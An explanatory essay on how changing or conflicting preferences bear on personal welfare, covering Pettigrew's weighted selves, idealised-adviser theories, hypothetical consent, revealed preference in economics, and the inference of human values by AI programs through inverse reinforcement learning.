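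One could avoid this by letting all of a person's possible selves judge each life, since most would probably despise the pill-taker. Bricker rejects this because his possible selves include people who made every mistake he might have made, and he doesn't see why he should care what they think of him. He suggests instead that such a sudden break in a person's preferences is close to death, so the satisfied pill-taker wouldn't really be him. This might work for a pill that changes everything overnight. But a milder pill that made someone content with a dull job would leave nearly all of their psychological continuity intact, and many people would object to it too.

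If getting what we prefer is good for us, it seems that we should be indifferent between pursuing what we want and changing our wants to match what we already have. In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Dorsey (2019) argues that this follows only with further assumptions, which someone who thinks satisfied preferences are good for us can reject.

Heathwood reports that Dorsey, in his later work, gives the example of Faith, who has the skills and training to become an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or she can take a pill that would make her permanently prefer being a highly regarded Air Force pilot. Dorsey hopes we will agree that taking the pill would be imprudent, even if Faith would get what she wanted either way. The risk that the pill might fail can't explain why it would be imprudent, because we are to assume that it works.

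A comparison with promises shows how this could be true. If you promise to help a friend move house, you have a reason to help. You don't have an equally good reason to make promises that are easy to keep, although that would also increase the number of promises you kept. Similarly, Faith's wish to be an astronaut may give her a reason to become one, but no reason to acquire another wish that she can satisfy.

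But the comparison may rule out too much. If only our present wishes give us reasons, the philosopher has no reason to go to Wyoming, and people who don't want children have no reason to consider how much they would love their children. We could accept the philosopher's move and still reject Faith's pill because the two changes happen differently. In Wyoming he would meet people and find things to like, whereas the pill bypasses Faith's judgment, much as the manipulators bypassed Sally's. This seems right, but it means that how much a satisfied preference counts can depend on where it came from.

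### Pettigrew's weighted average

To simplify his grids, Bykvist assumes that a person's feelings about their life stay the same throughout it. In practice, someone who doesn't want a child now may want one later, so one life can include both preferences. Pettigrew was in this position himself, having spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt.

In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he suggests thinking of a person as a group of selves with different values. The present self makes decisions for the whole group, and will soon hand that power to the next self. He compares the present self to a voter who has to consider other people's interests as well as their own. The value of an outcome is then a weighted average of how the different selves rate it:

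V = (w₁ × past rating) + (w₂ × present rating) + (w₃ × future rating)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. The future rating comes from the self that the choice would produce. If the outcome is uncertain, the person averages V over the possible outcomes, weighting each one by how likely they now think it is.

Suppose Rosa, who is 35, is deciding whether to have a child. She now rates staying childless at 10 and having a child at 4. If she stays childless, she will later rate that life at 8. If she has a child, she will rate her life as a parent at 13. For simplicity, her past selves get no separate weight.

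| | Present rating | Future rating | Equal weights | 0.4 present, 0.6 future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | 8 | **9** | 8.8 |
| Have a child | 4 | 13 | 8.5 | **9.4** |

Rosa should stay childless if her present and future preferences get equal weight, but she should have a child if the future ones get a weight above about 0.55. Weighting her preferences by how long she holds them, as Bricker's average does, would clearly favor having a child. If she has felt the same since she was 20 and lives to 85, her present view will cover 15 of her adult years and her later one 50, so the later view would get a weight of about 0.77.

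### Comparing one self's ratings with another's

The result also depends on whether 13 means the same to Rosa as a parent as it did before. Becoming a parent might have made her more effusive, so that she calls her life wonderful when she would once have called an equally good life fine. If her ratings as a parent are all a quarter too high, her 13 is equivalent to 10.4 on her earlier scale. With the future weight still at 0.6, having a child then scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10.4 = 7.84, which is below the 8.8 for staying childless, so the answer reverses even though the weights are the same.

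We couldn't learn which scale is right from Rosa's choices as a parent. If we multiply all of her ratings by the same positive number, her preferences stay in the same order and she makes the same choices.

Pettigrew considers several ways of putting different selves on one scale. One is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. This is simple, but it assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to every self. A self who is mildly pleased by everything would have as much influence as one with a passionate wish. Another method is to find something that both selves probably care about equally. For example, if childless Rosa rates avoiding a week of severe toothache at 2 and the parent rates it at 2.5, we could divide all the parent's ratings by 1.25, which turns her 13 into 10.4. But perhaps toothache really is worse when you have a baby to look after, in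 which case the correction is a mistake.

Bykvist points out that we make such comparisons all the time. It makes sense to say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, even if we disagree about how to measure love. He adds that some choices don't need an exact scale. If you would dislike your life in one case and like it in the other, as in the marriage example, you only need to know which rating is negative. Rosa's choice is harder because she would like her life either way.

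### Choosing the weights

According to Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew's theory holds that rationality requires of the weights only that they add up to 1. Pettigrew then suggests reasons for thinking that certain weights are more *reasonable* than others.

One reason to give weight to past and future preferences is that our decisions affect our future selves, so we owe them some consideration. Another is that we may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for us. If Blandine's savings from years of playing at weddings will pay for her physics degree, she has a reason to give some weight to her past self's preference for music. The debt might lead her to play in the band at weekends, though it would be odd if it obliged her to give up physics. Parfit's poet owes his younger self less if that self made no sacrifices that benefit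 him now.

Pettigrew also gives more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, because they share more of its memories and values. This stops people from abandoning their values as soon as others would be easier to satisfy, so it offers some protection against the complacency pill. In Rosa's case it favours staying childless, because the more parenthood would change her, the less weight her future self as a parent gets. Someone who suspects that she is too attached to her present life may think the more distant self should get more weight.

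Burri tests this idea on Fernando, one of Pettigrew's examples. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but knows that when he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, and closeness explains why, since Fernando is closest to his present self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's later wish because it is morally better.

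Pettigrew can accept this, because his list of reasons isn't meant to be complete. But weighting Fernanda's preferences by their moral quality changes the question from what she wants over her life to which of her wishes deserve respect. She is free to ask that about herself, but if her financial adviser did it for her, the adviser would be using their own morals to decide how she spends her pension.

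### Whether shifting weights let others exploit you

If Fernando always gives most weight to his current self, the weights change as he gets older. The philosopher Arif Ahmed used this kind of shift to object to Parfit's view that people may care less about more distant selves, arguing that someone who does so can end up paying and getting nothing in return.

Suppose Fernando can join or leave the charity scheme at any time for a fee of £100. At 30 he rates giving at 10 and keeping the money at 4. At 65 he will rate giving at 3 and keeping the money at 10. At each age, he gives his current ratings a weight of 0.7 and his ratings at the other age a weight of 0.3.

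| Age | Give to charity | Keep the money | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 | Pays £100 to join |
| 65 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 | Pays £100 to leave |

He has spent £200 and, if he leaves before his first pension payment, the charity gets nothing. With the same weights at both ages, he would have made the same choice both times and paid at most one fee. Critics take this as a sign that the shifting weights are irrational.

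Pettigrew argues that being open to exploitation doesn't make a person irrational. This is plausible if we take seriously his comparison between a person and a group. If a town elects one council that builds a cycle lane and then another that removes it, the town has wasted money, but neither council has necessarily acted irrationally.

Fernando could also avoid the loss without fixing his weights. If at 30 he foresees that he will leave, he can decline to join, or look for a scheme that he can't leave. If he instead gave his 30-year-old self a fixed weight of 0.7 for life, he would be deciding at 65 mainly by values he no longer held, rather like the monk whose younger self wanted the door locked. Avoiding that may be worth losing £200. The objection is more serious if the reversals are frequent or expensive, as they would be for someone who keeps quitting degrees halfway through.

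### How much help the formula gives

Burri's main complaint is that the theory offers little practical guidance, although Pettigrew wants people to be able to use it. It allows almost any weights, so Fernando can get either answer from it. She thinks the formula is mostly useful after a decision, for checking whether the decision fits any set of weights. Pettigrew accepts that the theory leaves a lot of leeway. He thinks it can be rational to adopt a child you don't currently want, because of the weight you give to your future selves. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

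The formula is slightly more useful than she allows, because Rosa can use it to see what her decision depends on. If she trusts her ratings, she only has to decide whether her future self deserves a weight above or below 0.55, and she may be confident about that without an exact figure. If she isn't sure about the scale, she can see that lowering the parent's 13 to 10.4 raises the threshold to about 0.71. A future weight of 0.8 would favour having a child on either scale.

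In a review of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that Pettigrew is too quick to dismiss higher-order utilities, which measure how much people value having certain values. Pettigrew rejects them as a solution after only three pages, though he returns to them later. They matter to Giang, another of his characters, who takes everything seriously but wishes he could value frivolity a little more. Similarly, two women might both rate parenthood at 4 now, even though one would love to become someone who wants children and the other dreads becoming that person. One reply is that if each woman is rating her whole life, including the person she would become, the 4 should already include these feelings. The woman who longs to want children then probably shouldn't rate parenthood as low as the woman who dreads it.

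The philosopher L. A. Paul objects that Rosa can't know her future rating, because having a child might be a transformative experience. Pettigrew's approach lets her use probabilities instead. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that she would rate parenthood at 13 and a 30% chance that she would still rate it at 4. Her expected future rating is 10.3, so with a future weight of 0.6, having a child scores only 7.78 and she should stay childless. The chance that she would rate parenthood at 13 would have to be about 89% before having a child scored higher than staying childless.

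Her estimate would have to come largely from other parents, whose love for their children may bias their answers. Paul also doubts that a person who bases such a choice on statistics about other people is choosing authentically. Rosa could reduce both problems by looking after her sister's baby for a few weeks. She would learn something about broken nights and her own patience, though not how she would feel about a child of her own.

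## Asking what a better-informed self would want

Even after weeks of looking after her sister's baby, Rosa would have to guess how she would feel about a child of her own. Some philosophers would consider her idealised preference, which is what she *would* want if she knew everything relevant and reasoned well, rather than what she wants at any actual time. The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874, and it appeals because people often want things that would do them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. People can also not want things they would love, such as a fruit they have never tasted.

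### An adviser who knows everything

People shouldn't always do what they would do if they knew everything, because a fully informed person has different needs. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but a version of her who knew everything wouldn't need to.

Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser, an idea he first published in 1986. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who knows both facts. Railton's procedure has four steps.

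1. Start with the actual person, including their tastes and circumstances. This means choosing a date, since Rosa at 35 may differ from Rosa at 50.
2. Give them all the facts about themselves and their situation, and enough imagination to grasp every option vividly. Lonnie needs some medical knowledge. Rosa needs to know what decades of parenthood would be like for her.
3. Remove any mistakes in how they reason from ends to means. Railton doesn't correct the ends themselves, so a selfish person may get a selfish adviser.
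4. Ask the adviser what they would want to want if they were in the actual person's place. Lonnie-Plus would choose clear fluids, after allowing for how much Lonnie would dislike them.

Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and what is available, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Lonnie-Plus bases his recommendation on those same facts.

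Nobody can consult such an adviser, but Railton thinks trial and error often has a similar effect. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and he feels better. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, even if he never learns why they help. This kind of learning works best when people make the same choice repeatedly and soon feel the results, so it won't help Rosa much. Railton accepts that some people never recognise their most basic interests.

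The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that wishes *make* things good for people should want to correct those wishes. Sobel reports Enoch's comparison with a watch, whose battery we replace because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to fix. Sobel replies that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart is picturing a marriage she won't get, so we can learn little from her wish about the marriage she will get.

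Asking what a better-informed self would want works well when someone has a fact wrong. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. The same question can also settle some changes of mind. If your father refuses the flat in April only because he wrongly thinks you are leaving town, then with the right information he would still want it, as he did in March.

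### Lives that one person can't compare

Rosa's adviser would need to know far more than a fact about a landlord or a puppy. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that idealising with full information is unworkable. According to crazy88's post, he starts from the claims that people can't evaluate some lives without living them and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias.

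Suppose Rosa's adviser lives for forty years as a parent and then goes back to live the same years without children. She might spend the second life missing her family. If she lived the childless life first, she might find small children unbearably noisy. So her advice could depend on which life she lived first. The order in which people learn things can affect even everyday judgements, such as how much they like someone they have just met.

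Researchers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best can control for the effect of tasting order by having people cleanse their palates between flavours and by varying the order, as Sobel notes in his later article. But forty years of parenthood might permanently change a person in a way that a spoonful of ice cream doesn't. We could still vary the order by imagining a hundred advisers, half of whom live as parents first. If seventy of the hundred recommended having a child, it would still be unclear whether Rosa should follow the majority or whether one order gives a fairer view.

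The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. The adviser would look back on all these lives from a single point of view, which might be nothing like her point of view during some of them. Recovering all the memories at once might also drive her mad. We could require her to stay sane, but perhaps nobody enough like Rosa to advise her could.

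Norlin's (1995) review of an article by Connie Rosati from the same year describes a related problem. Someone might have to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness, but fully appreciating each one requires already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would need to be so changeable that she had no settled character, and so no basis for preferring either life.

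Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't prove that one is impossible. He suggests a more modest standard, under which the adviser knows everything that the person is *capable* of knowing. This is closer to what real advisers can offer. Rosa can learn about sleep, money and her own patience, even if no single version of her could fully understand both lives. But she may still be unable to say which life is better, because the answer may depend on what she can't learn.

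### Advice from a stranger

Rosati also doubted that people have any reason to listen to such an adviser. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to sympathise with the friends to understand how this makes them feel. But if the woman lacks that sympathy, she may not care what a sympathetic version of her would want. In the same way, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate wants them to.

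Railton's account can handle the pie case, because his adviser has to consider what it would be like to be the actual person, who would hate eating it. The case of the tactless woman is harder, because the adviser may want her to become a different sort of person. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. If the woman sometimes wishes she were kinder, advice to be gentler appeals to something she already cares about, but Rosati's objection still stands if she has never wished it.

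Sobel thought a better-informed adviser might even conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Having experienced perfection, the adviser might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. Although she knows more, her verdict could be unfair, because it could come from the contrast between the two lives even if the ordinary one was pleasant enough. The healthy Margo may have made a similar mistake when she refused in advance to be treated if she developed dementia.

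Dan Egonsson, another philosopher, questions what a person gains when others satisfy an informed wish that she doesn't have. Suppose Rosa's adviser would want a child, and Rosa has one but never comes to want it. It is hard to see how she benefits. The problem is smaller with an untried fruit, because someone who likes the taste will want more. An idealised preference is therefore better evidence of welfare if the actual person would come to share it.

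For euthanasia and forced psychiatric treatment, Egonsson asks instead whether it would be morally right to act on an informed wish that conflicts with the actual one. If a patient refuses medication now but would accept it if informed and rational, doctors who act on the informed wish still have to medicate someone who is refusing.

### Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent

An idealised preference may still affect what others are allowed to do. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, accepts that this sounds odd at first. If you are thirsty, water that *would* have been there under other conditions doesn't help. And if a patient would agree to treatment because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the treatment without any need for her hypothetical consent.

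But Enoch thinks some cases show that it does matter. Suppose two patients need a blood transfusion to survive. One would refuse it because he is afraid of needles, and the other because she is a Christian Scientist with a religious objection to transfusions.

| Patient | If awake and refusing | If unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid of needles | A transfusion overrides his decision, but not a deep commitment | A transfusion is permissible |
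| Christian Scientist | A transfusion overrides her decision and a deep commitment | A transfusion still goes against a deep commitment |

Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the unconscious man, but he isn't sure which of the other transfusions are wrong overall. He is confident, though, that treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating the man who is afraid. He explains this by saying that her faith is part of who she is, whereas the man might gladly be rid of his fear. The explanation can't be that she would still refuse if she were fully rational, since we can suppose that neither patient would. It also can't be that she would be upset afterwards, since the difference remains even if she would be happy about the transfusion.

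This helps with the worry that hypothetical consent adds nothing. An unconscious patient might agree to treatment because she fears death, loves life or wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know her reason, as long as she would agree. If a patient would refuse for religious reasons, the doctor can respect her refusal without sharing her religion.

Enoch separates two concerns about autonomy, *non-alienation* (living in line with your deep commitments) and *sovereignty* (having the final say). If he asks for the salt and his daughter withholds it to protect his health, she isn't threatening any deep commitment, but the decision is still his. Hypothetical consent can answer concerns about non-alienation but not about sovereignty, because what someone would have decided under other conditions can't replace what they did decide. For the same reason, Enoch says, no claim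 about what someone would have agreed to can make sex permissible after they refuse.

If a psychiatric patient refuses medication, showing that she would agree if she were well doesn't give the doctors her permission. It may show that treatment fits her deep commitments, which is a reason to give it. The doctors still need to explain why she shouldn't have the final say now, for instance because she has lost decision-making capacity. They also shouldn't assume that a better-informed version of her would share their values, for example that she would put health before religion because any rational patient would, instead of asking what she is committed to.

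Deep commitments can also conflict with what someone would agree to. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is as committed to his faith as anyone, but who would give in and ask for a transfusion if he were awake. Enoch isn't sure what to do in this case, but thinks both the commitment and the likely consent matter.

### When informed selves still disagree

More information won't settle Fernando's dilemma about his pension. Even if the younger and the older Fernando both knew exactly what the charity does and how the portraits would turn out, they would still disagree. Railton's procedure gives each of them an adviser, but no way to choose between the advisers. Sobel called this the problem of too many voices. We could follow the advice from one age, but that choice seems arbitrary. We could also combine the advice from different ages, but then we would have to choose weights,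 as Pettigrew does.

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, thinks people should judge the idealised options from the perspective of their present self, since it is the only one they can occupy. Deciding what to do then partly means deciding who to be. Rosa at 35 would hear from both a well-informed parent and a well-informed childless woman, and then choose between them. This approach respects her authority over her own life. But Horne recognises that the approach seems to go against the reason for idealising, which was that the present self may not be a good judge.

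In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that it is unclear what it means to align an AI system with someone's preferences when those preferences change or conflict. They think a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant might help Rosa find out about both lives without pushing her towards either. That is a sensible way to treat her, but it doesn't tell her which of her informed selves to follow.

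### Extrapolated volition

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of idealisation for a future superintelligent machine. He called it *coherent extrapolated volition* and described it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. The machine would act on the wishes that humanity as a whole would come to share under those conditions.

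In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky explains the method using the example of a person about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. A machine that only predicted her choices would hand her the glass. He wants the machine to separate her values from her beliefs, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and work out her choice again. Suppose she values drinking water at 10 and drinking bleach at −1,000, and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the glass holds bleach. By her beliefs, drinking it is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99. If the machine is 99% sure that the glass holds bleach, then by its beliefs drinking it is worth 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −989.9. Her values are the same in both sums, so the machine should bring her water.

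Yudkowsky prefers this to giving a machine a list of wishes, because the programmers might leave out something important. But he admits that an accurate model of how people decide would be very messy, and that it would be hard to get a consistent set of wishes from it.

Crazy88's post points out that Yudkowsky needs only a sufficiently accurate way to find out what is good for a person, whereas Railton is trying to define it. Some of Sobel's objections may therefore be weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal. The post suggests simulating versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No version has to live every life, so none has to lose its memory. But someone has to decide which versions get seats. If most possible paths drove a person mad, most versions chosen at random would be mad. For Rosa, the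 number of seats given to versions of her who became parents would work much like Pettigrew's weights.

Carlsmith objects that idealising may not give a unique answer. Rosa might want a child after ten years of talking to families, but not after ten years of travelling, even if both versions of her knew the same facts. We could ask an idealised Rosa which process to trust, but different idealised Rosas might disagree about that too. Carlsmith thinks people can still consult the selves they might become, as long as they take responsibility for the decision and don't assume that one set of those selves already defines the right answer. A friend advising Rosa can be fairly confident if every reasonable way of informing her leads to the same choice. If the results differ, the friend can explain why, but Rosa will have to decide which of her possible selves to listen to.

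## Reading preferences from choices

A friend can ask Nadia what she wants, but a company or a computer program often has only a record of what she does. Suppose she sets a 30-minute limit on a video app at breakfast, then dismisses the warning that evening and watches for two hours. By the simplest rule of revealed preference, watching for two hours shows that she prefers two hours to 30 minutes, because she could have stopped, but setting the limit shows the opposite preference.

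### Two people with the same record

A longer record of choices may not help. Suppose the pleasure of the extra 90 minutes is worth 8 to Nadia and the next day's tiredness is worth −10. At breakfast she weighs both correctly and sets the limit. In the evening, present bias makes her count only 60% of the tiredness, or −6, so she keeps watching.

Omar uses the app in exactly the same way, but he copes better with short nights, so the harm from tiredness is only 6 for him. He weighs that harm correctly in the evening but exaggerates it at breakfast, perhaps because he is still sleepy.

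| | Real value of the extra 90 minutes | How it looks at breakfast | How it looks in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 10 = −2, so she sets a limit | 8 − 6 = 2, so she keeps watching |
| Omar | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 10 = −2, so he sets a limit | 8 − 6 = 2, so he keeps watching |

Nadia would be better off keeping to her limit and Omar would be better off ignoring his, but they make the same choices every day. An observer would need to know something besides their choices to tell them apart.

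Knowing why the preference changed would help. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economic model of how people gather information before a decision, suggests judging by the earlier preferences if the person gave in to temptation, and by the later ones if their circumstances changed, for example through illness or parenthood. But a log of how many minutes someone spent on something doesn't show which of these happened.

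### What economists do with the conflict

One common answer in economics is the long-run criterion, which ignores the extra weight people give to the present. It treats Nadia's limit as her real preference and what she does in the evening as a lapse. This gives a definite answer, but it would give the same answer for Omar, who doesn't lapse in the evening.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe a disagreement about whether to trust a person's earlier or later choice when the two conflict. Some people trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation. Others trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel conclude, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

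Asking Nadia which of her choices should count doesn't resolve the conflict either. She has to answer at some time, and if she answers at breakfast, she is again choosing from a distance. *The self-unalignment problem*, an online post about AI, similarly notes that a person's preferences about their own preferences can conflict too. It adds that "what she wants" could mean what she ends up doing, what each side of her wants, or the best bargain between the sides. For Nadia, the first might mean two hours, the second two different answers, and the third one hour.

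Bernheim and Rangel propose counting only the rankings that no choice contradicts. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. They treat the time of choosing as an "ancillary condition", which can affect what Nadia does but isn't part of what she gets. This rule doesn't determine whether 30 minutes or two hours is better for her. But it does count two hours as better than four if, no matter when she chooses, she never watches for four hours when she could stop at two.

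They prove that these rankings never form a cycle, so every finite set of options has at least one that nothing else beats. They also prove that any rule that draws more distinctions will sometimes overrule a choice.

The drawback is that the rule often gives little guidance on long-term plans. Suppose someone counts anything after today at 95% of its value and doesn't discount in any other way. She can have a reward worth 100 in 30 days, or a smaller one on any day before that. On the last day before the big reward, she would accept anything worth more than 95. If she foresees this, then a day earlier she would accept anything above 95% of 95, or about 90. Working back to today, she would accept anything above about 21. Yet if she had to make a binding choice today, she would wait for the 100 unless the immediate reward was worth more than 95. Her choices conflict over everything between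 21 and 95, so the rule doesn't rank those rewards against the 100. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule may be useful for everyday procrastination but not for retirement saving.

An economist can get more answers by leaving out choices that people made under a misunderstanding. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, step off the kerb and get hit by a car coming from the right, but their choice to step out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Similarly, if the app hid the time and Nadia thought she had been watching for 40 minutes, her evening choice would be poor evidence of what she wanted. If she kept track of the time throughout, this reason for leaving out her choice doesn't apply.

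Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only choices that people make all at once and can't revise. In their savings model, the best plan is then the one that looks best at the start. This gives plans much more weight, but someone must first decide that a binding choice is a better guide than a series of small ones.

### Whether there is a consistent chooser inside

The long-run criterion assumes that Nadia has a settled preference that her evening behaviour hides. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people generally have such preferences. They use "preference purification" to mean treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this practice treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell,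 and that nobody has explained how this inner agent thinks or why its preferences would be consistent.

In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. Students who were choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational to value a mug more than twice as highly because you have been told it is yours. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and a student may have no true underlying valuation.

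They also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter depending on which is in front. Suppose Joe had unlimited intelligence, information and self-control but the same feelings. He would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health, but he couldn't calculate how to weigh one against the other. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he makes no mistake by taking whatever is in front. Nadia might likewise know everything about the videos and the tiredness and still lean one way at breakfast and the other in the evening.

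This objection applies less directly to Bernheim and Rangel, who say they define welfare by choices alone and make no claim about underlying objectives. Where choices conflict, they accept that there may be no answer. Infante and colleagues call Bernheim and Rangel's approach only "similar to" preference purification. The resemblance is closest when Bernheim and Rangel discard choices as misinformed, but even then they use other choices the person made and don't invent a consistent chooser.

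Talk of mistakes is also harmless in some cases. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. They also allow that a model with two competing systems in the mind may suit a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit. If Nadia resets her limit every morning and is annoyed with herself every night, she is more like that drug user than like Joe. Her annoyance is good evidence that she is in conflict, but it doesn't prove that the preference behind it is the right one.

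*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality from structural rationality, which roughly concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. An adviser could then look for a ranking that makes Nadia's attitudes coherent without claiming that part of her already holds it. But she could become coherent by giving up either the limit or the late nights. Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice, in which a professional who has to act adjusts a client's inconsistent answers to make them usable, without claiming to have discovered what the client really wants.

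### Programs that infer what people value

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to build machines that work out people's goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and learns which actions score well. In *inverse* reinforcement learning, the program starts with a person's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. This can be more useful than copying the actions. A program that copied Nadia would play videos for two hours, but one that had correctly inferred that she wanted to relax and still sleep well could suggest an audiobook.

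In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell looked for the reward function under which a person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. By 2008, researchers had begun to assume instead that people are "noisily rational", meaning they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip at random. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If stopping were worth 1 more to Nadia than continuing, she would stop on about 73% of evenings. If she continues on nine evenings out of ten, a program using this formula infers that continuing is worth about 2.2 more to her than stopping, and that the tenth evening was a slip. If she continues because of a regular weakness in the evenings, the program has inferred the opposite of what she values.

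Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to fix this by having a program infer biases and false beliefs along with preferences. In their example, a small grid of streets has a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. A simulated walker called Alice heads for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Her detour is informative because someone who simply preferred donuts would have gone straight to them, and someone who was never tempted would have taken the short route. Nadia's limit is evidence of the same kind.

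In one test, a walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, only slightly better than even odds, whereas a program that ignored temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Other explanations were also possible. For example, if the noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, she might have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

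Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain Alice's and Beth's routes. People gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. But they had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, which gave them a strong hint.

The program can detect temptation because Evans and colleagues built a model of it into the program. That model includes walkers who give too little weight to later outcomes but not walkers who worry about them too much, so the program would mistake Omar for someone like Nadia.

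### Why the same behaviour fits opposite values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the problem is much more general. It describes a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the person's values into actions, including all of their skill, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the actions and has to work out both parts.

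Suppose continuing to watch scores +1 for Nadia and stopping scores −1. If she is a perfect maximiser, who always picks the highest score, she continues. If the scores are reversed and she is a perfect *minimiser*, who always picks the lowest score, she still continues. The two reversals cancel out in every situation, so a perfect maximiser of any reward function behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of its negative. An imperfect planner's choices can also be explained by reversing both the scores and how the planner uses them, so Nadia's whole day has at least four explanations.

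| Explanation | What Nadia values | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Setting limits at breakfast and breaking them at night | Always does what scores best |
| Minimiser | Setting no limits, or keeping them | Always does what scores worst |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Does the same whatever she values |
| Present-biased | A good night's sleep more than the extra videos | Undercounts tomorrow's tiredness in the evening |

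Watching Nadia for longer can't rule any of these out, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. *Any* reward function fits her behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. A program that tries to help her may therefore do great harm. Whatever it does, she might have a reward function for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

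Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning a maximiser into a minimiser takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The indifferent planner is simple too, because it just lists what Nadia does.

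A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details. This last part of the argument is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is very short.

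The result is compatible with knowing what Nadia values. We don't seriously consider that she is brilliant at getting the opposite of what she wants, because we know what people are like. Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs *normative assumptions*, and infer that people share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational. Common sense rules out the perfect minimiser, but Omar is a bigger concern in practice because many people do worry too much about tomorrow.

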